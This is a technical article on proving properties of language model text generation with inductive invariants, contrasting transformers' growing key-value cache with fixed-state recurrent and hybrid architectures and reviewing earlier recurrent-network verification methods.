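# Fixed-state sequence models and the invariant-based verification of text generation

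## Text generation as a loop, and what it takes to prove something about every step

A language model produces text by repeating one operation. It takes the text so far, computes how likely each possible next piece is, picks a piece, appends it and starts over. Programmers call this a loop, and computer science has a well-established way of proving that a loop never does a specified bad thing, no matter how long it runs. The prover looks for an inductive invariant, which is a set of situations that includes the loop's starting point and nothing bad, and in which one repetition always leads from a situation in the set to another in the set.

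Whether the method is useful for language models depends heavily on what a model carries from one repetition of the loop to the next. Transformers, the design behind most large language models today, carry a record that grows with every word. Fixed-state sequence models, of which Mamba is the best known, store the same number of values however long the text is. Recurrent neural networks, the usual choice for language before transformers, also have a fixed-size state, and researchers built invariant methods for them.

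### One token at a time

Models handle text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a program that bounds the probability of unwanted answers, gives the standard definitions. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. This computation is called a forward pass. Generation stops when the model produces a special end token. In practice, whoever runs the model also sets a maximum length and cuts the answer there.

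*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a loop: compute the next-token distribution from the current text, draw one token from it, append that token, and repeat. The system may draw the token at random or always take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. Either way, each output becomes part of the next input, so an odd choice at token 40 can affect every token after it.

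Proof methods for loops require defining the loop's parts. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, use the usual formal object, a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a starting state, and a relation that pairs each state with its possible next states. For a language model, the state is everything the model carries from one token to the next and needs to continue. A step takes the current state and one token and yields a new state. The allowed inputs are the tokens that can arrive at each step, and the bad states are the ones we want to rule out.

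The state can be defined in more than one way. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of links between control theory and language models, uses the text itself. Its state space is the set of all token sequences of any length, and every step adds a token to the end. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) first consider the transformer's key-value cache, the stored intermediate results for all earlier tokens. They call this description exact but impractical for safety analysis, because the cache grows with every step. They therefore use a single internal vector from the latest token, and train a network to estimate from it whether the answer is on course to become offensive. This can work as an early-warning system, but the vector leaves out most of what the model needs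 to continue, so a proof about the vector alone would not cover the model.

The analyst must define the allowed inputs just as carefully. In Nosrati and colleagues' formulation, each step either takes a token imposed from outside, such as part of a user's prompt, or generates one. The analyst specifies in advance which tokens can be imposed, while the model and the decoding rule determine which can be generated. Greedy decoding allows exactly one next token, barring ties. Plain random sampling allows all of them, because the formula that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities never yields exactly zero. Every string is therefore possible, however unlikely, and the most anyone can prove about a given sentence is a bound on its probability. Proving that it never appears requires a decoding rule that excludes some tokens.

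Nazeri and colleagues define harmful output using the notion of a safety property from program verification. They specify a set of harmful answers such that if an answer is in the set, so is every continuation of it. For example, once a model has printed somebody's password, no later text can undo that, so "never prints the password" is a safety property. Without a length limit, "eventually answers the question" is not a safety property, because no finite piece of text violates it. It is a liveness property, and proving it requires an argument that the loop makes progress, which invariants alone do not supply.

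### An invariant on a loop small enough to check by hand

One example is a loop whose state is a single number x, which starts at 0. At each step the loop receives an input u from outside, anywhere between −1 and 1, and replaces x with u − x/2. The bad states are those where x is 3 or more, and the question is whether the loop can ever reach one.

One way to find out is to compute the reachable set, meaning all the states the system can be in after some number of steps, over all allowed inputs. After one step x lies in [−1, 1], after two in [−1.5, 1.5], and after three in [−1.75, 1.75]. After n steps the endpoints are ±(2 − 2^(1−n)), so x never reaches 2, let alone 3. This pattern is easy to spot, but there is usually no such pattern for a neural network with thousands of interacting numbers in its state.

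An invariant avoids the need for one. The desired property itself, "x is less than 3", holds at the start but cannot serve as the invariant, because a step can break it. If x = −10, for example, the next value can be as high as 6. The loop never reaches −10, but a check that looks at one step in isolation cannot use that fact. Armoni et al., writing about induction in formal verification, point out that a true property is often not inductive by itself, and that one then has to find a stronger property that is.

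Here the interval [−2, 2] works. It contains 0. If x is in it, x/2 and u are each at most 1 in size, so the new x is at most 2 in size and is still in the interval. No number in the interval is 3 or more. These three checks prove that x stays below 3 at every step, for every possible sequence of inputs, and they involve the arithmetic of only one step.

Finding the interval is the hard part. *Bounded Model Checking and Induction* (2003) notes that the rule is in theory adequate for any valid property, but that using it generally takes creativity. Jacoby and colleagues observe that automatically discovering an invariant strong enough to exclude the bad states is typically undecidable, which means that no algorithm solves every case. The common response is to search only among invariants of some simple form.

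The interval [−2, 2] is slightly too big, since x can get arbitrarily close to 2 but never reaches it. A set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly more is called an over-approximation. The extra states can't make a proof of safety wrong, because if the larger set avoids the bad states, so does the reachable set. A verification method is sound if everything it proves is true, and most practical methods stay sound by over-approximating. The drawback is false alarms, which occur when the larger set includes bad states that the system never reaches. For example, the interval [−5, 5] is also closed under the step (from 5 or −5 the next value is at most 3.5 in size), so it is a valid invariant, but it contains 3, 4 and 5, so it can't be used to prove the property in question.

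*Abstract Interpretation*, an ENS overview of the theory behind many such methods, explains that undecidability makes it impossible to build a tool that always terminates, is always sound and never raises a false alarm. False alarms are therefore not always a sign of poor engineering. Patrick Cousot, one of the theory's founders, presents approximation as the way to cover all possible cases despite this limit.

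A computer cannot store an arbitrary set of points in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it can store a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate, which together make a box. Boxes are one example of an abstract domain, the family of shapes an analysis uses to approximate sets. After each step, the analysis encloses the result in a shape from this family and continues from there. The choice of domain can decide whether a proof exists. For the loop above, intervals give a one-line proof, but upper limits alone, sets of the form "x is at most c", give none. Whatever c is, such a set includes large negative values of x that the step turns into positive values above c, so the set is not closed under the step.

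### A fixed number of steps, or every step

The number of steps that a guarantee covers is its horizon. Jacoby and colleagues give a toy recurrent network in which a bound on the output holds for five steps but can fail on the sixth. The network has one memory unit, which adds each input to its stored value and resets to zero whenever the total would be negative. Inputs lie between −3 and 3. The output stays below 16 for five steps because each step adds at most 3, for a total of at most 15. A sixth consecutive input of 3 brings the output to 18, so the five-step proof is correct but can't be extended to six steps.

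Testing cannot prove a property even for a finite number of steps, because it covers only the runs that somebody tried. Wadhwa and colleagues stress that sampling rarely produces low-probability answers, and that two runs of the same evaluation can lead to different conclusions about a model. If a thousand samples contain no harmful answers, the standard confidence formula that Nazeri and colleagues use gives an upper bound of about 0.5% on the true rate, at 99% confidence. That bound applies to only one prompt, one length limit and one sampling setting. In a demonstration by Nazeri and colleagues, the same model on the same prompt gave no harmful samples at a sampling temperature of 0.7 (a setting that controls how random the draws are) and four at a temperature of 1.0.

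Unrolling is more thorough. The analyst copies the step k times and feeds each copy's output into the next, which gives a computation without a loop. Existing tools can analyze this computation for all inputs at once, so they miss no error within k steps. Chip designers have long used a version of this idea called bounded model checking. Clarke, Biere and colleagues (2001), who helped develop it, list incompleteness among its disadvantages, because failing to find an error within the bound does not show that there is none. According to lecture slides from TU Graz (2023), it would show this if one knew the largest k that matters. A circuit with finitely many states has such a k, because after enough steps it can reach no new states.

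If the state is the text written so far, no state ever recurs, because each step makes the text longer. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) model generation this way in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, as a chain whose states are token sequences. They therefore stop at a depth limit, by default 20 tokens, and also cut off any token with a probability below 0.5%. Some cutting is unavoidable. One of their test models plans manufacturing operations with a vocabulary of just 53 tokens, and the full tree of 20-token sequences would still have about 3 × 10^34 leaves. They count all the probability they cut off as uncertainty in the result, and they state that finding no violation does not certify that none exists. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) also works with bounded generation.

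Bounded guarantees can still be useful. For a manufacturing plan of a dozen operations, a guarantee covering 20 tokens may be enough. Every deployed model also has a maximum output length, so a guarantee up to that length is logically as good as one for every length. But long bounds take a lot of computation to verify. The tree of possible answers grows exponentially with length, and an unrolled network gets bigger with every step, while the worst-case difficulty of verifying a network is exponential in its size. Checking an invariant takes one step's worth of analysis whether the text has a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand.

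### Why the size of the state matters

To check an invariant, one applies the step to a set of states and checks whether the result lies inside the same set. This does not quite make sense if the state gains coordinates at every step, because a box for the state after 50 tokens has the wrong number of dimensions for the state after 51. One would need a separate set for each length and an argument that every step leads from each set into the next. That may be possible for particular models, but the classical methods solve a different problem.

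A limited context window makes the number of distinct states finite. In Nazeri and colleagues' definition, the model uses only the latest C tokens and drops the oldest one whenever it adds a new one. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of 1,000 tokens, the number of states has about 4,700 digits, which is too large for finiteness to help in practice. The window by itself also gives no compact description of which states are safe.

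Recurrent networks did not have this difficulty, because they keep one vector of fixed length and overwrite it at each token. Jacoby and colleagues found invariants for small recurrent networks, but by the time they published, transformers were already replacing recurrent networks in language processing. Nosrati and colleagues attribute the change to recurrent networks' trouble with long-range dependencies and to their step-by-step processing, which slows training. State-space models have since brought back the fixed state in a form that trains in parallel. In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) write the update of one layer as h_t = gate(x_t) · h_{t−1} + inc(x_t). The layer multiplies the old state by one quantity and adds another, and it computes both from the current input. The loop x ← u − x/2 has this form, with the gate fixed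 at −1/2, while Mamba computes a new gate for every token. Alsmann and Lange note that formal verification of state-space models "remains largely unexplored".

A fixed-size state removes the obstacle that growth creates, but it is only a precondition, and an invariant may still not exist. An interval could hold the state when the gate was −1/2 because that gate shrinks the old state at every step. Jacoby and colleagues' memory unit has in effect a gate of 1, so it can accumulate forever, and no bounded set contains all its future values. A real model stacks many layers, each with gates that depend on the output of the layer below, so a proof about the whole state also has to bound the inputs of every layer. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, find that existing verifiers for sequence models either analyze inputs of a given length or, where they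 use invariants, fix the horizon in advance.

An invariant is useful only if it is tight enough to prove something, and [−5, 5] was not. Xie and Alanwar measure looseness, which is their bound on the effect of a tiny input change divided by the true effect. In models they trained without regard to verifiability, looseness ranged from 508 to about 178,000.

Xie and Alanwar's certificates concern classifiers, which read a document, possibly after a very long stretch of other text, and return a label. All the tokens come from outside, and the analyst fixes in advance what they can be. Generation differs because each next token depends on the model's state. If a set of states is closed under every token in the vocabulary, it is also closed under the tokens the model chooses, so the invariant still holds during generation. But it constrains only the numbers in the state vector. To prove that a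 given sentence never appears, one must also show which tokens the model can pick from states inside the set, and a set large enough to be closed under every token may allow the model to pick nearly any of them.

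## What transformers and recurrent models carry from one token to the next

An invariant is a statement about a model's state, so we can't write one without knowing exactly what the state contains. Many of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 (models whose parameters anyone can download) combine a transformer's growing key-value cache with recurrent states of fixed size. A proof about such a model has to cover both.

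### Attention and its cache

An attention layer computes three vectors from each token's internal representation: a query q, a key k and a value v. Shin (2026), in *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs*, gives the standard formula for the output at token t. Written out, it is

o_t = w_1 v_1 + … + w_t v_t, where w_i = exp(q_t·k_i/√d) / Σ_j exp(q_t·k_j/√d).

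Here d is the number of entries in a key, and the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens up to t. The layer scores the current query against every key so far, uses the softmax to convert the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and averages the values with those weights.

The next step needs every old key and value because the next query does not exist until the next token arrives. Suppose keys, queries and values are single numbers, and the cache holds a key of 1 with value 10 and a key of −1 with value 20. A query of 3 gives an output of about 10.02, and a query of −3 gives about 19.98. Anything stored in place of the two entries would have to produce both outputs. The exponential also never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every entry stays in the formula. A program could store the text and recompute the keys and values each time, but the text also grows with each token.

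An attention layer never changes a cache entry after writing it. A server can therefore recover the cache for an earlier point in the text by cutting off the later entries, as Wang, Yin and colleagues point out in *PrefixChain* (2026). A server can't recover an earlier recurrent state this way, because the model overwrites the state at each token.

Linear attention removes the growth by changing the attention formula. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hypic* that it replaces the exponential with a product φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is some function applied to the query and the key separately. The query then factors out of the sum over the past, leaving the sum of φ(k_i)v_iᵀ over all earlier tokens. This sum is a matrix of fixed size, and each new token adds one term to it. Because the terms overlap in the same matrix, the layer can no longer look up one token in isolation.

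### Fixed-size updates in one notation

Plain linear attention only ever adds. Later designs also fade or erase old content, and they fit the same equation as state-space layers:

h_t = T_t h_{t−1} + u_t.

T_t multiplies the old state, and u_t is what token t writes. The state h may be a vector or a matrix. The layer computes its output by applying a read vector or read matrix to h. The table lists the main variants.

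| Layer | T_t | u_t | Quantities that depend on the current input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-invariant state-space layer | A | B x_t | x_t |
| Mamba | diagonal, entries exp(−rΔ_t) | Δ_t B_t x_t | Δ_t, B_t, x_t |
| minGRU | diagonal, entries 1 − z_t | z_t c_t | z_t, c_t |
| Mamba-3 | exp(−r_tΔ_t) times a rotation R_t | λ_tΔ_t B_t x_t, plus a share of the previous write | r_t, Δ_t, R_t, λ_t, B_t, x_t |
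| Gated DeltaNet | g_t(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) | β_t k_t v_tᵀ | g_t, β_t, k_t, v_t |
| Kimi Delta Attention | (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) Diag(g_t) | β_t k_t v_tᵀ | g_t, β_t, k_t, v_t |

In a time-invariant layer, training fixes A, B and the read matrix C. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, unroll the recurrence and find that an input x from n steps ago contributes C Aⁿ B x to the output. The weighting depends only on the distance n, so a word fades at the same rate whether an important sentence or filler follows it.

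In Mamba, how quickly old information fades depends on the text, which is why people call it selective. For each token, Mamba computes a positive step size Δ_t and multiplies each state coordinate by exp(−rΔ_t), where r is a positive rate fixed in training. With r = 1, a step size of 0.1 keeps about 90% of the old value and gives the new input a weight of 0.1, while a step size of 2 keeps about 14% and gives the new input a weight of 2. *TIDES* (2026), a paper on a related state-space model, notes that the original Mamba has a separate rate for each state coordinate, while Mamba-2 has a single decay rate per head (one of several parallel copies of the mechanism inside a layer).

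*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original Mamba paper describes one formula for the write term, while the released code uses a simpler one. The table shows the formula from the code. A proof about the published formula would apply to a slightly different model from the one in the code.

The minGRU layer, a simplified GRU, uses the current input to compute a candidate c_t and a number z_t between 0 and 1 for each coordinate of its state. The coordinate's new value is a weighted average, with weight 1 − z_t on the old value and z_t on the candidate. Xie and Alanwar observe that the write in both Mamba and minGRU becomes small whenever the decay is close to 1, so a coordinate that keeps its content for a long time also takes in little from each token.

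The decays in Mamba and minGRU all lie between 0 and 1, which limits what these layers can compute. One example is parity, or whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A layer can compute parity by rotating a two-number state 180 degrees at every 1 and leaving it unchanged at every 0. Mamba-3 obtains such rotations by treating pairs of state coordinates as complex numbers. Its T_t is a decay times a set of 2×2 rotations whose angles depend on the input. In the experiments of Lahoti and colleagues, Mamba-3 solved synthetic arithmetic tasks almost perfectly, while Mamba-2, and Mamba-3 without the rotations, did no better than guessing. The rotations make verification harder, however, because boxes fit rotating states poorly.

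Mamba-3 also has a three-term recurrence. It computes the new h from the old h, the current token's write and the previous token's write, with the fraction λ_t setting the balance between the two writes. The model therefore needs both h and the previous write to continue the text, so both belong to its state.

Gated DeltaNet uses the gated delta rule, which combines a decay with a targeted erase. The state is a matrix that associates keys with values. At each token, the layer multiplies the matrix by a decay g_t between 0 and 1. It then looks up what the matrix returns for the new key, subtracts the result from the new value, and writes a fraction β_t of the difference under that key. Suppose each value is a single number, the state is (5, 3), and there is no decay. A token with key (1, 0), value 7 and β = 1 changes the state to (7, 3). With β = 1/2, it becomes (6, 3). Mamba-2's additive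 write would have given (12, 3).

In terms of T_t, the erase is the matrix I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ. It changes the state only along the direction of the key, so it is called a rank-one erase. Because keys have length 1 and β_t lies between 0 and 1, the erase never makes the state longer, and Shin uses this to bound how far rounding errors can build up. Unlike Mamba's diagonal update, the erase can mix coordinates, with negative weights. For the key (0.6, 0.8) and β = 1, the matrix has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), so each new coordinate is a positive multiple of its old value minus 0.48 times the other coordinate's old value.

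Kimi Delta Attention gives each row of the state its own decay, while Gated DeltaNet has one per head. The decays vary a lot between models. In *DASC*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) evaluated the gates at a fixed representative input and found a median decay of 0.969 per token in Qwen3-Next, which halves a stored value in about 22 tokens. The median for Kimi Linear was 0.471, which halves a stored value in less than one token.

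In every row of the table, T_t and u_t are independent of the state h. The layer computes whatever varies in them from its current input, and Mamba-3 also uses the previous input. In LSTMs and GRUs, which are older recurrent networks, the gates also depend on the previous state. In the newer layers, once the inputs are given, each step is a multiplication and an addition, so any sequence of steps reduces to one multiplication and one addition. For layers without Mamba-3's extra term, Liu and colleagues use this to store the effect of a whole passage as one matrix T_C and one end state S_C. If such a layer is in state h before the passage, it is in state T_C h + S_C afterwards, whatever came earlier.

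This is exact for one layer with fixed inputs, but not for a stack of layers. The second layer's input is the first layer's output, which depends on the first layer's state, so the gates in higher layers depend indirectly on the past. Many of these layers also run a short convolution, which mixes the last few inputs before the layer computes anything else. In Qwen3.8-27B, an example given by Wang and colleagues, the convolution spans four tokens, so the model has to keep the projected inputs of the preceding three. These inputs take up little memory, but the model can't continue without them, so an invariant has to cover them too.

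### How large the two kinds of state are

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, has 24 recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers and 8 attention layers. Each recurrent layer has 32 heads, and each head keeps a 128 × 128 matrix. Calculated using Shin's method, the recurrent state holds 24 × 32 × 128 × 128, or about 12.6 million, numbers at any text length. Each attention layer stores 4 keys and 4 values of 256 numbers per token, so the 8 layers add 2 × 8 × 4 × 256 = 16,384 numbers to the cache for every token. The cache matches the recurrent state in size at 768 tokens, roughly a page and a half of English. After 100,000 tokens, it holds about 1.6 billion numbers, 130 times as many as the recurrent state.

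The size ratio in bytes depends on how many bits are used to store each number. In *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) put one recurrent state of the same model at about 49 MiB and the cache for one token at about 32 KiB, a ratio of roughly 1,500. This is consistent with storing the state at 32 bits per number and the cache at 16, which doubles the ratio of 768.

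Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is at the other end of the scale. Its recurrent state takes up about 222 MiB, according to Wang and colleagues. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the model's cache takes up 22.9 GiB at a million tokens, about a hundred times as much, even though its attention layers store keys and values in compressed form.

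A fixed-size state can still be large for a verifier. A box for the recurrent state of Qwen3.5-4B has 12.6 million intervals, and each step of an analysis has to update all of them. This is feasible, since the model itself does comparable work at each token. But methods that track relations between pairs of coordinates would have to handle about 80 trillion pairs.

### Does a growing state rule out induction?

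Induction can prove things about a transformer even though the transformer's state changes shape with every token. Program verifiers have long handled the same problem, in arrays whose length is not known in advance, by using invariants that quantify over the entries, such as "every element written so far is positive". Such an invariant stays the same length however long the array gets.

A key-value cache allows the same approach. Because the attention weights are positive and add up to one, the output of an attention head lies in the convex hull of the cached values, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. The hull of two values, for example, is the line segment between them. *Design Principles for Sequence Models via Coefficient Dynamics* (2025) includes a short proof that the output stays in the hull. *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (2020) treats this as a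 limitation and proposes a way around it. The limitation is useful for verification because if every cached value lies in a convex set V, so does the output, however many entries the cache has.

The rest of the argument is derived from this fact and is not a published result. Suppose a toy transformer has two layers, every internal vector is a single number, and the token embeddings (the numbers that represent the tokens at the network's input) lie between −1 and 1. Layer 1 computes each value as twice its input, so every cached value and every attention output lies in [−2, 2]. The layer adds its attention output to its input, which gives a result in [−3, 3]. Layer 2 computes each value as half its input, so its cached values lie in [−1.5, 1.5], and the sum of its input and its attention output lies in [−4.5, 4.5]. None of these bounds depends on the length of the text.

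For a real model, one chooses a set V_ℓ for each layer ℓ, working upward from the vocabulary in the same way. The feed-forward networks between attention layers are continuous, so they map bounded sets to bounded sets. The invariant is that, in every layer ℓ, every cached value lies in V_ℓ. An empty cache satisfies it. Each step leaves the old entries unchanged, so only the new ones need checking. Layer 1 computes its new value directly from a token, so that value lies in V_1. The output of layer 1 is then an average of values in V_1 plus terms with known bounds, so the new value in layer 2 lies in V_2, and so on up to the last layer. The proof is an induction over tokens, with an induction over layers inside each step.

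It shows that every value in the cache and every score the model assigns to a next token stays within fixed limits at any length. Many transformers allow an even shorter proof. They divide each layer's input vector by its root mean square, which gives a vector of 4,096 numbers a length of at most 64 before the learned scaling. The values are therefore bounded whatever the earlier layers do. Because this result holds for nearly every transformer, including badly behaved ones, we can't infer much from it about what any of them will write.

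The same approach works for keys. Rotary position encoding, a common way to represent word order, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position but leaves their length unchanged, so a bound on the length of the keys holds at every position. If queries and keys are bounded, all scores lie between some −s and s, and each of t tokens receives a weight between e^(−2s)/t and e^(2s)/t. No single token can therefore dominate a head's output in a long enough text. But if s is 10, the upper limit is about 485 million divided by t, which is uninformative until the text has hundreds of millions of tokens.

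The invariant loses a lot of information because it allows any attention weights. It ignores the comparison between queries and keys that makes attention useful, and it loses the order and position of tokens. For example, a head may copy the value of the latest token, but the convex hull also contains the value of every other token, so the analysis must allow the head to output the value of a word from the first page.

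An invariant that constrains each cache entry separately also loses information about which entries occur together. Suppose an opening bracket has value 1, a closing bracket has value −1, and a head gives all brackets equal weight. In correctly nested text, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point, so the head's output is never negative. But the invariant "every value is 1 or −1" allows a cache full of closing brackets, which would give an output of −1. Proving that the output is never negative requires an invariant about the whole sequence, here that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones, and a proof that the model maintains it. Program verifiers use such invariants for arrays, including statements about every pair of positions in a sorted list, but finding them for a trained network is harder.

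A box around a recurrent state also ignores which coordinate values occur together, but there are more ways to improve it. With a fixed list of coordinates, a relation between two of them is a single inequality that standard methods can search for. In a cache, the corresponding statement must cover all pairs of entries, including entries that do not exist yet. A growing state therefore rules out the kind of invariant that most automatic tools search for. Induction is still possible with entry-by-entry invariants, which are easy to prove but coarse.

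### Windows that limit the cache

A transformer's state stops growing if the model discards old entries. A maximum context length stops the growth in principle, but the limit can be very high. Kimi K3 accepts a million tokens, and its 24 attention layers each store 512 numbers per token, so a full cache holds over 12 billion numbers.

Sliding-window attention sets a much lower limit, because each layer attends only to the latest w tokens and drops anything older. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) uses a window of 128 tokens, as do some released models. A model whose attention layers all have such windows is a fixed-state model under the definition of state used for invariants. Its update is also simple, since each layer drops its oldest entry, moves the rest down one place and adds a new one.

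A stack of only sliding-window layers has a finite memory. Each layer reads outputs of the layer below from up to w − 1 tokens back, so each added layer extends the stack's reach by w − 1 tokens. With 24 layers and a window of 128, nothing more than 24 × 127 = 3,048 tokens back can affect the next token. If the model encodes only relative positions, a guarantee that covers every text of up to 3,049 tokens therefore covers every longer text. This is like verifying a circuit when the largest number of steps that matters is known. Adding a recurrent layer removes this limit, because its decay shrinks old contributions without making them exactly zero.

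*Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes two ways in which developers mix attention into recurrent models. They add either a few layers of full attention or sliding-window attention, and only sliding-window attention keeps memory constant. One model in the paper's experiments has five recurrent layers for each sliding-window layer and a window of 2,048 tokens. Its state remains fixed in size even though it is a hybrid in the everyday sense.

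### What the leading open models use

The most capable open-weight models mostly keep some attention over the full text. Tan and colleagues compared 11 of the highest-scoring ones as of September 22, 2026. Five have recurrent layers: GLM-5.3-Flash, Kimi K3 and three versions of Qwen3.8. About three quarters of the layers in each are recurrent. The other six use various forms of attention without a recurrent state. One of these, K2-Horizon, has full attention in every layer. All 11 have some way to look up individual earlier tokens.

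Models of very different sizes use the three-to-one ratio. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the larger Qwen3.5 models have 40, 48 and 60 layers, of which 10, 12 and 15 respectively are full attention. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* lists 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of compressed attention. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that also uses Kimi Delta Attention at this ratio. Its developers chose that layer over Gated DeltaNet after experiments with models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, in which mathematics scores rose by about 2 to 6 percentage points.

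Hybrids have quickly become common. In a wider list of model releases, Tan and colleagues classify as hybrid none of the 6 models from 2022 and 2023, 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 of the 27 from 2026 up to September. These figures overstate the spread of recurrent layers because they include models that mix different kinds of attention. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, is one exception to the trend. It released models that used mostly linear attention, went back to full attention, and later combined full attention with sparse attention, in which each token attends only to selected earlier tokens.

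Purely recurrent language models are much smaller. Lahoti and colleagues tested Mamba-3 at up to 1.5 billion parameters. Falcon Mamba, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2024, has no attention layers and about 7 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 400 times as many. Larger purely recurrent models may exist, but none is among the 11 models in the comparison.

### What remains of the fixed-state argument in a hybrid

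A hybrid's state still grows with every token, but more slowly than a transformer's. Yu and colleagues have evidence that the attention layers matter too much for a proof about the recurrent part to cover nearly all of the model. They gave two hybrids, Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, a simple test of finding one fact in a long text, and set parts of the stored state to zero before the models answered. Zeroing the recurrent states lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, while zeroing the attention cache lowered it from 100% to zero.

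Yu and colleagues found that the recurrent part remains important in harder tasks, such as combining several facts. Shin reduced the recurrent state of Qwen3.5-4B to 8 bits per number, and the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 60% to 34.5%. Reducing the cache to only 4 bits per number left the score almost unchanged, at 59.5%. A proof therefore has to cover both the recurrent state and the cache.

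The fixed-state argument holds unchanged for the three recurrent layers below Qwen3.5's first attention layer, because their inputs come only from the tokens and from one another. The argument is weaker for every recurrent layer higher up, because these layers receive vectors that contain attention outputs, which depend on a cache of unlimited length.

The convex-hull argument again gives a fixed set that contains the attention outputs at any length, and hence a fixed set of possible inputs for the recurrent layers above. One can then look for a combined invariant in which the state of each recurrent layer ℓ lies in a set H_ℓ and every cached value of each attention layer ℓ lies in a set V_ℓ. Checking it again takes only one step of analysis, whatever the length of the text. The check succeeds if each recurrent layer has a suitable set H_ℓ for the inputs it can receive. Whether such a set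 exists depends on the layer's decays.

The combined invariant treats attention as an outside disturbance. At every token, the analysis must allow the attention output to be anywhere in the hull, regardless of the text and of where the output was one token earlier. In a real model, the output depends on both. In the retrieval test, for example, the models answered correctly because attention selected a particular cache entry, and the combined invariant does not record which one.

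## How recurrent networks were verified

Most of what researchers know about proving properties of a fixed-size neural state comes from classical recurrent networks. The simplest kind computes its new state as

h_t = σ(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t−1} + b).

Here x_t is the current input, the matrices W_x and W_h and the vector b are learned in training, and σ is an activation function applied to each coordinate separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Mamba only multiplies its old state by a decay and adds a new term, but a classical recurrent network also passes the old state through σ, and this causes much of the difficulty in verifying it.

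*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that existing methods mainly address robustness over a fixed horizon. A robustness proof takes one input sequence, such as a voice sample, and shows that the network gives the same answer for every sequence that differs from it by at most ε at each step. The answer is usually a label, and all the inputs come from outside the network.

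### One copy of the network per step

In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) consider an agent whose actions in an environment are controlled by a recurrent ReLU network. They show that, over a run of limited length, this network is equivalent to a feed-forward network, which has no memory and passes its input through its layers once. They construct the feed-forward network by unrolling the recurrent one into a copy for each step. Their procedure is sound, and for bounded runs it is also complete, meaning it can settle every question of the supported form, given enough time.

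The tool RNSVerify translates the unrolled network into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 if the unit passes its input on and 0 if it outputs zero. Once all these variables are fixed, the rest of the problem is linear and easy to solve. The solver looks for a run that violates the property, and if there is none, the property holds.

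Jacoby and colleagues calculate that unrolling a network with n memory units for t steps adds (t − 1)·n nodes. The number of nodes grows linearly with t, but the number of on/off patterns doubles with every ReLU. Eight units over 20 steps give 160 ReLUs and 2^160 patterns. A good solver rules out most patterns without trying them, but it is not guaranteed to do so quickly.

Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies one set of linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies another is NP-complete. Such an input is easy to check once found, but finding one is at least as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are easy to check. The exact solvers in use can take exponential time in the worst case, though NP-completeness does not imply that every algorithm must.

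### One copy and a bound that grows with time

Jacoby and colleagues avoid the copies by analyzing a single step at an unspecified time t. They turn each memory unit into an ordinary input whose value the solver can set, and add one more input for t. The result, which they call the snapshot network, has only one more node than the original, whatever the horizon.

If the solver could choose any memory value, it would nearly always find a violation. The method therefore needs an invariant that limits the memory at time t. The toy network has one memory unit, which adds up inputs between −3 and 3 and never drops below zero. Its invariant is m ≤ 3(t − 1). The factor is t − 1 because at step t the memory m holds the result of the previous step.

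The proof that the output stays below 16 for five steps then has three parts. First, the memory is 0 at t = 1, so the invariant m ≤ 3(t − 1) holds there. Second, for the inductive step, the solver looks for a case where the invariant holds and the input x is at most 3, but the new memory value max(0, m + x) is more than 3t. It finds none, so whenever the invariant holds at one step, it also holds at the next. Third, the solver looks for an output of 16 or more with t between 1 and 5. It again finds none, because even at t = 5 the memory is at most 12 and the output at most 15, so the property holds.

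To find the number 3 automatically, Jacoby and colleagues restrict the search to a template,

α_l(t − 1) ≤ m ≤ α_u(t − 1),

in which only the slopes α_l and α_u are unknown. For one memory unit they use binary search. If the inductive step fails for a slope α_u, the bound is too tight and the search tries a larger slope. If the inductive step succeeds but the property does not follow, the bound is too loose and the search tries a smaller one. In the toy example, the inductive step needs a slope of at least 3, and the property needs 4α_u + 3 < 16, or a slope below 3.25. A search that starts with the range from −100 to 100 tries 0, 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125, and the last of these works.

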